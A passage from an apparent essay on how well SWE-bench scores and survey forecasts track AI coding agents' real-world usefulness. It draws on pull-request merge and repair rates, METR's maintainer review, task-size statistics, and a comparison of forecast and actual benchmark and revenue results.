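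Acceptance rates for actual pull requests are also higher than METR's. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. Projects merged about 71% of them. The rate was 64% for bug fixes, and by agent it ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Users choose which tasks to give an agent, and reviewers can ask for changes before they merge, so these figures are compatible with METR's.

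A merged patch may still need repair. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes.

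Subtracting 24 points from a Verified score is not a sound way to estimate how useful a model is, because the adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR also had no maintainer from Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark's tasks.

### Small repairs in familiar projects

Even if maintainers accepted every patch, the benchmark would cover only a small part of software work. Brand and Denain report for Epoch AI that 87% of the Verified tasks are bug fixes, 9% add a feature and 4% reorganise existing code. The engineers who screened the tasks estimated that 39% would take under 15 minutes, 52% would take 15 minutes to an hour, and only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. The human-written fixes changed five lines on average in the first group and 14 in the second.

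The time estimates may be too low. METR had engineers try four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain point out that this is a tiny sample and that the engineers may not have known the projects well.

The tasks are small largely because of how the benchmark's makers chose them. Requiring tests favours isolated bugs. OpenAI's screening also removed vague reports, though engineers often have to find out what a vague request means before they write any code.

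Models have probably also trained on much of the public code of the five largest projects, which supply over 80% of the tasks. That could help them even when they can't reproduce an individual fix. The scores therefore don't directly measure how well a model would work on a company's private code, which may also be in another language.

Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation of SWE-bench would be "strong evidence" that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects without help. Several models have since reached saturation. However, METR found that a fix may pass the tests and still need changes before a project would accept it. High scores are also much weaker evidence that models can design a system or decide what to build.

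### Good forecasts of scores, poor forecasts of revenue

Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 also predicted the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some gave 80% intervals, which are ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
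| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

These figures come from Epoch AI, which later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3%, possibly without recalculating the intervals. Respondents were close on most benchmarks, but revenue was almost twice their median forecast. Since everyone was predicting the same number, one surprising year could explain the low figure of 57.7%.

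The survey caused part of the error. It gave the three companies' starting revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but their total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8 times.

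Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same kind of mistake. She scored her own answers in a post on Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. She notes that people are usually thought to make the opposite mistake, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be.

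Revenue depends on prices, advertising and how many people have heard of a product, as well as on what AI can do. It may also jump when a model becomes good enough for a particular job, even if its benchmark scores rise only a little. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. One explanation it discusses is that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. That model scored only three points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the previous best for a single attempt.

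Epoch AI's tests on its own work show how such a threshold could arise. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks such as designing charts and planning research. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but every task still counted as a failure because a person would have had to find and correct the mistakes. Epoch AI had removed one task, making basic charts, because a model could now usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI had partly automated that step. Going from meeting 90% of the requirements to meeting all of them may save far more work than going from 50% to 60%.

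General indexes don't remove the difficulty. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### When a narrow question is worth asking

People usually defend narrow questions by saying that they can be settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the aim of its expert panel as "precise, policy-relevant predictions" in place of overconfident proclamations. Broader questions, such as the survey milestone for writing simple Python programs, are often harder to check. METR needed paid experts to judge its patches, and those experts rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted.

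Even revenue is ambiguous, because companies count it differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the full amount, as You and Bye note. By comparison, a run of SWE-bench Verified is cheap, and the rules can state exactly what counts as a pass.

This defence works well for readers whose decision depends on the skill that the benchmark measures. A Python maintainer deciding whether to let AI draft small fixes can learn a lot from a forecast of Verified scores, provided that the scores still separate good models from bad ones. A difference between 96% and 97% wouldn't help with that decision. An investor or a government that wants to know how many programmers companies will employ also needs evidence on how scores relate to employment. That evidence has to be recent, because METR's figures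 are for models that scored far lower than those of 2026.

It is better to forecast the outcome alongside the score. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) recommends choosing benchmarks that bear on larger questions, such as whether AI can move from narrow tasks to messy, open-ended jobs. The AI Futures Project's survey for 2026, run with AI Digest, includes benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. If scores rise as forecast and uplift doesn't, readers will know that the link between the two was weaker than they thought.

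Forecasters could also predict the result of a repeat of METR's study, with new models and recent issues. Averaging over several hundred patches would smooth out much of the disagreement among maintainers. But before the question opened, somebody would have to commit to paying for the reviews. Otherwise, like the CodeContests market, it could stay unresolved for lack of a published result.
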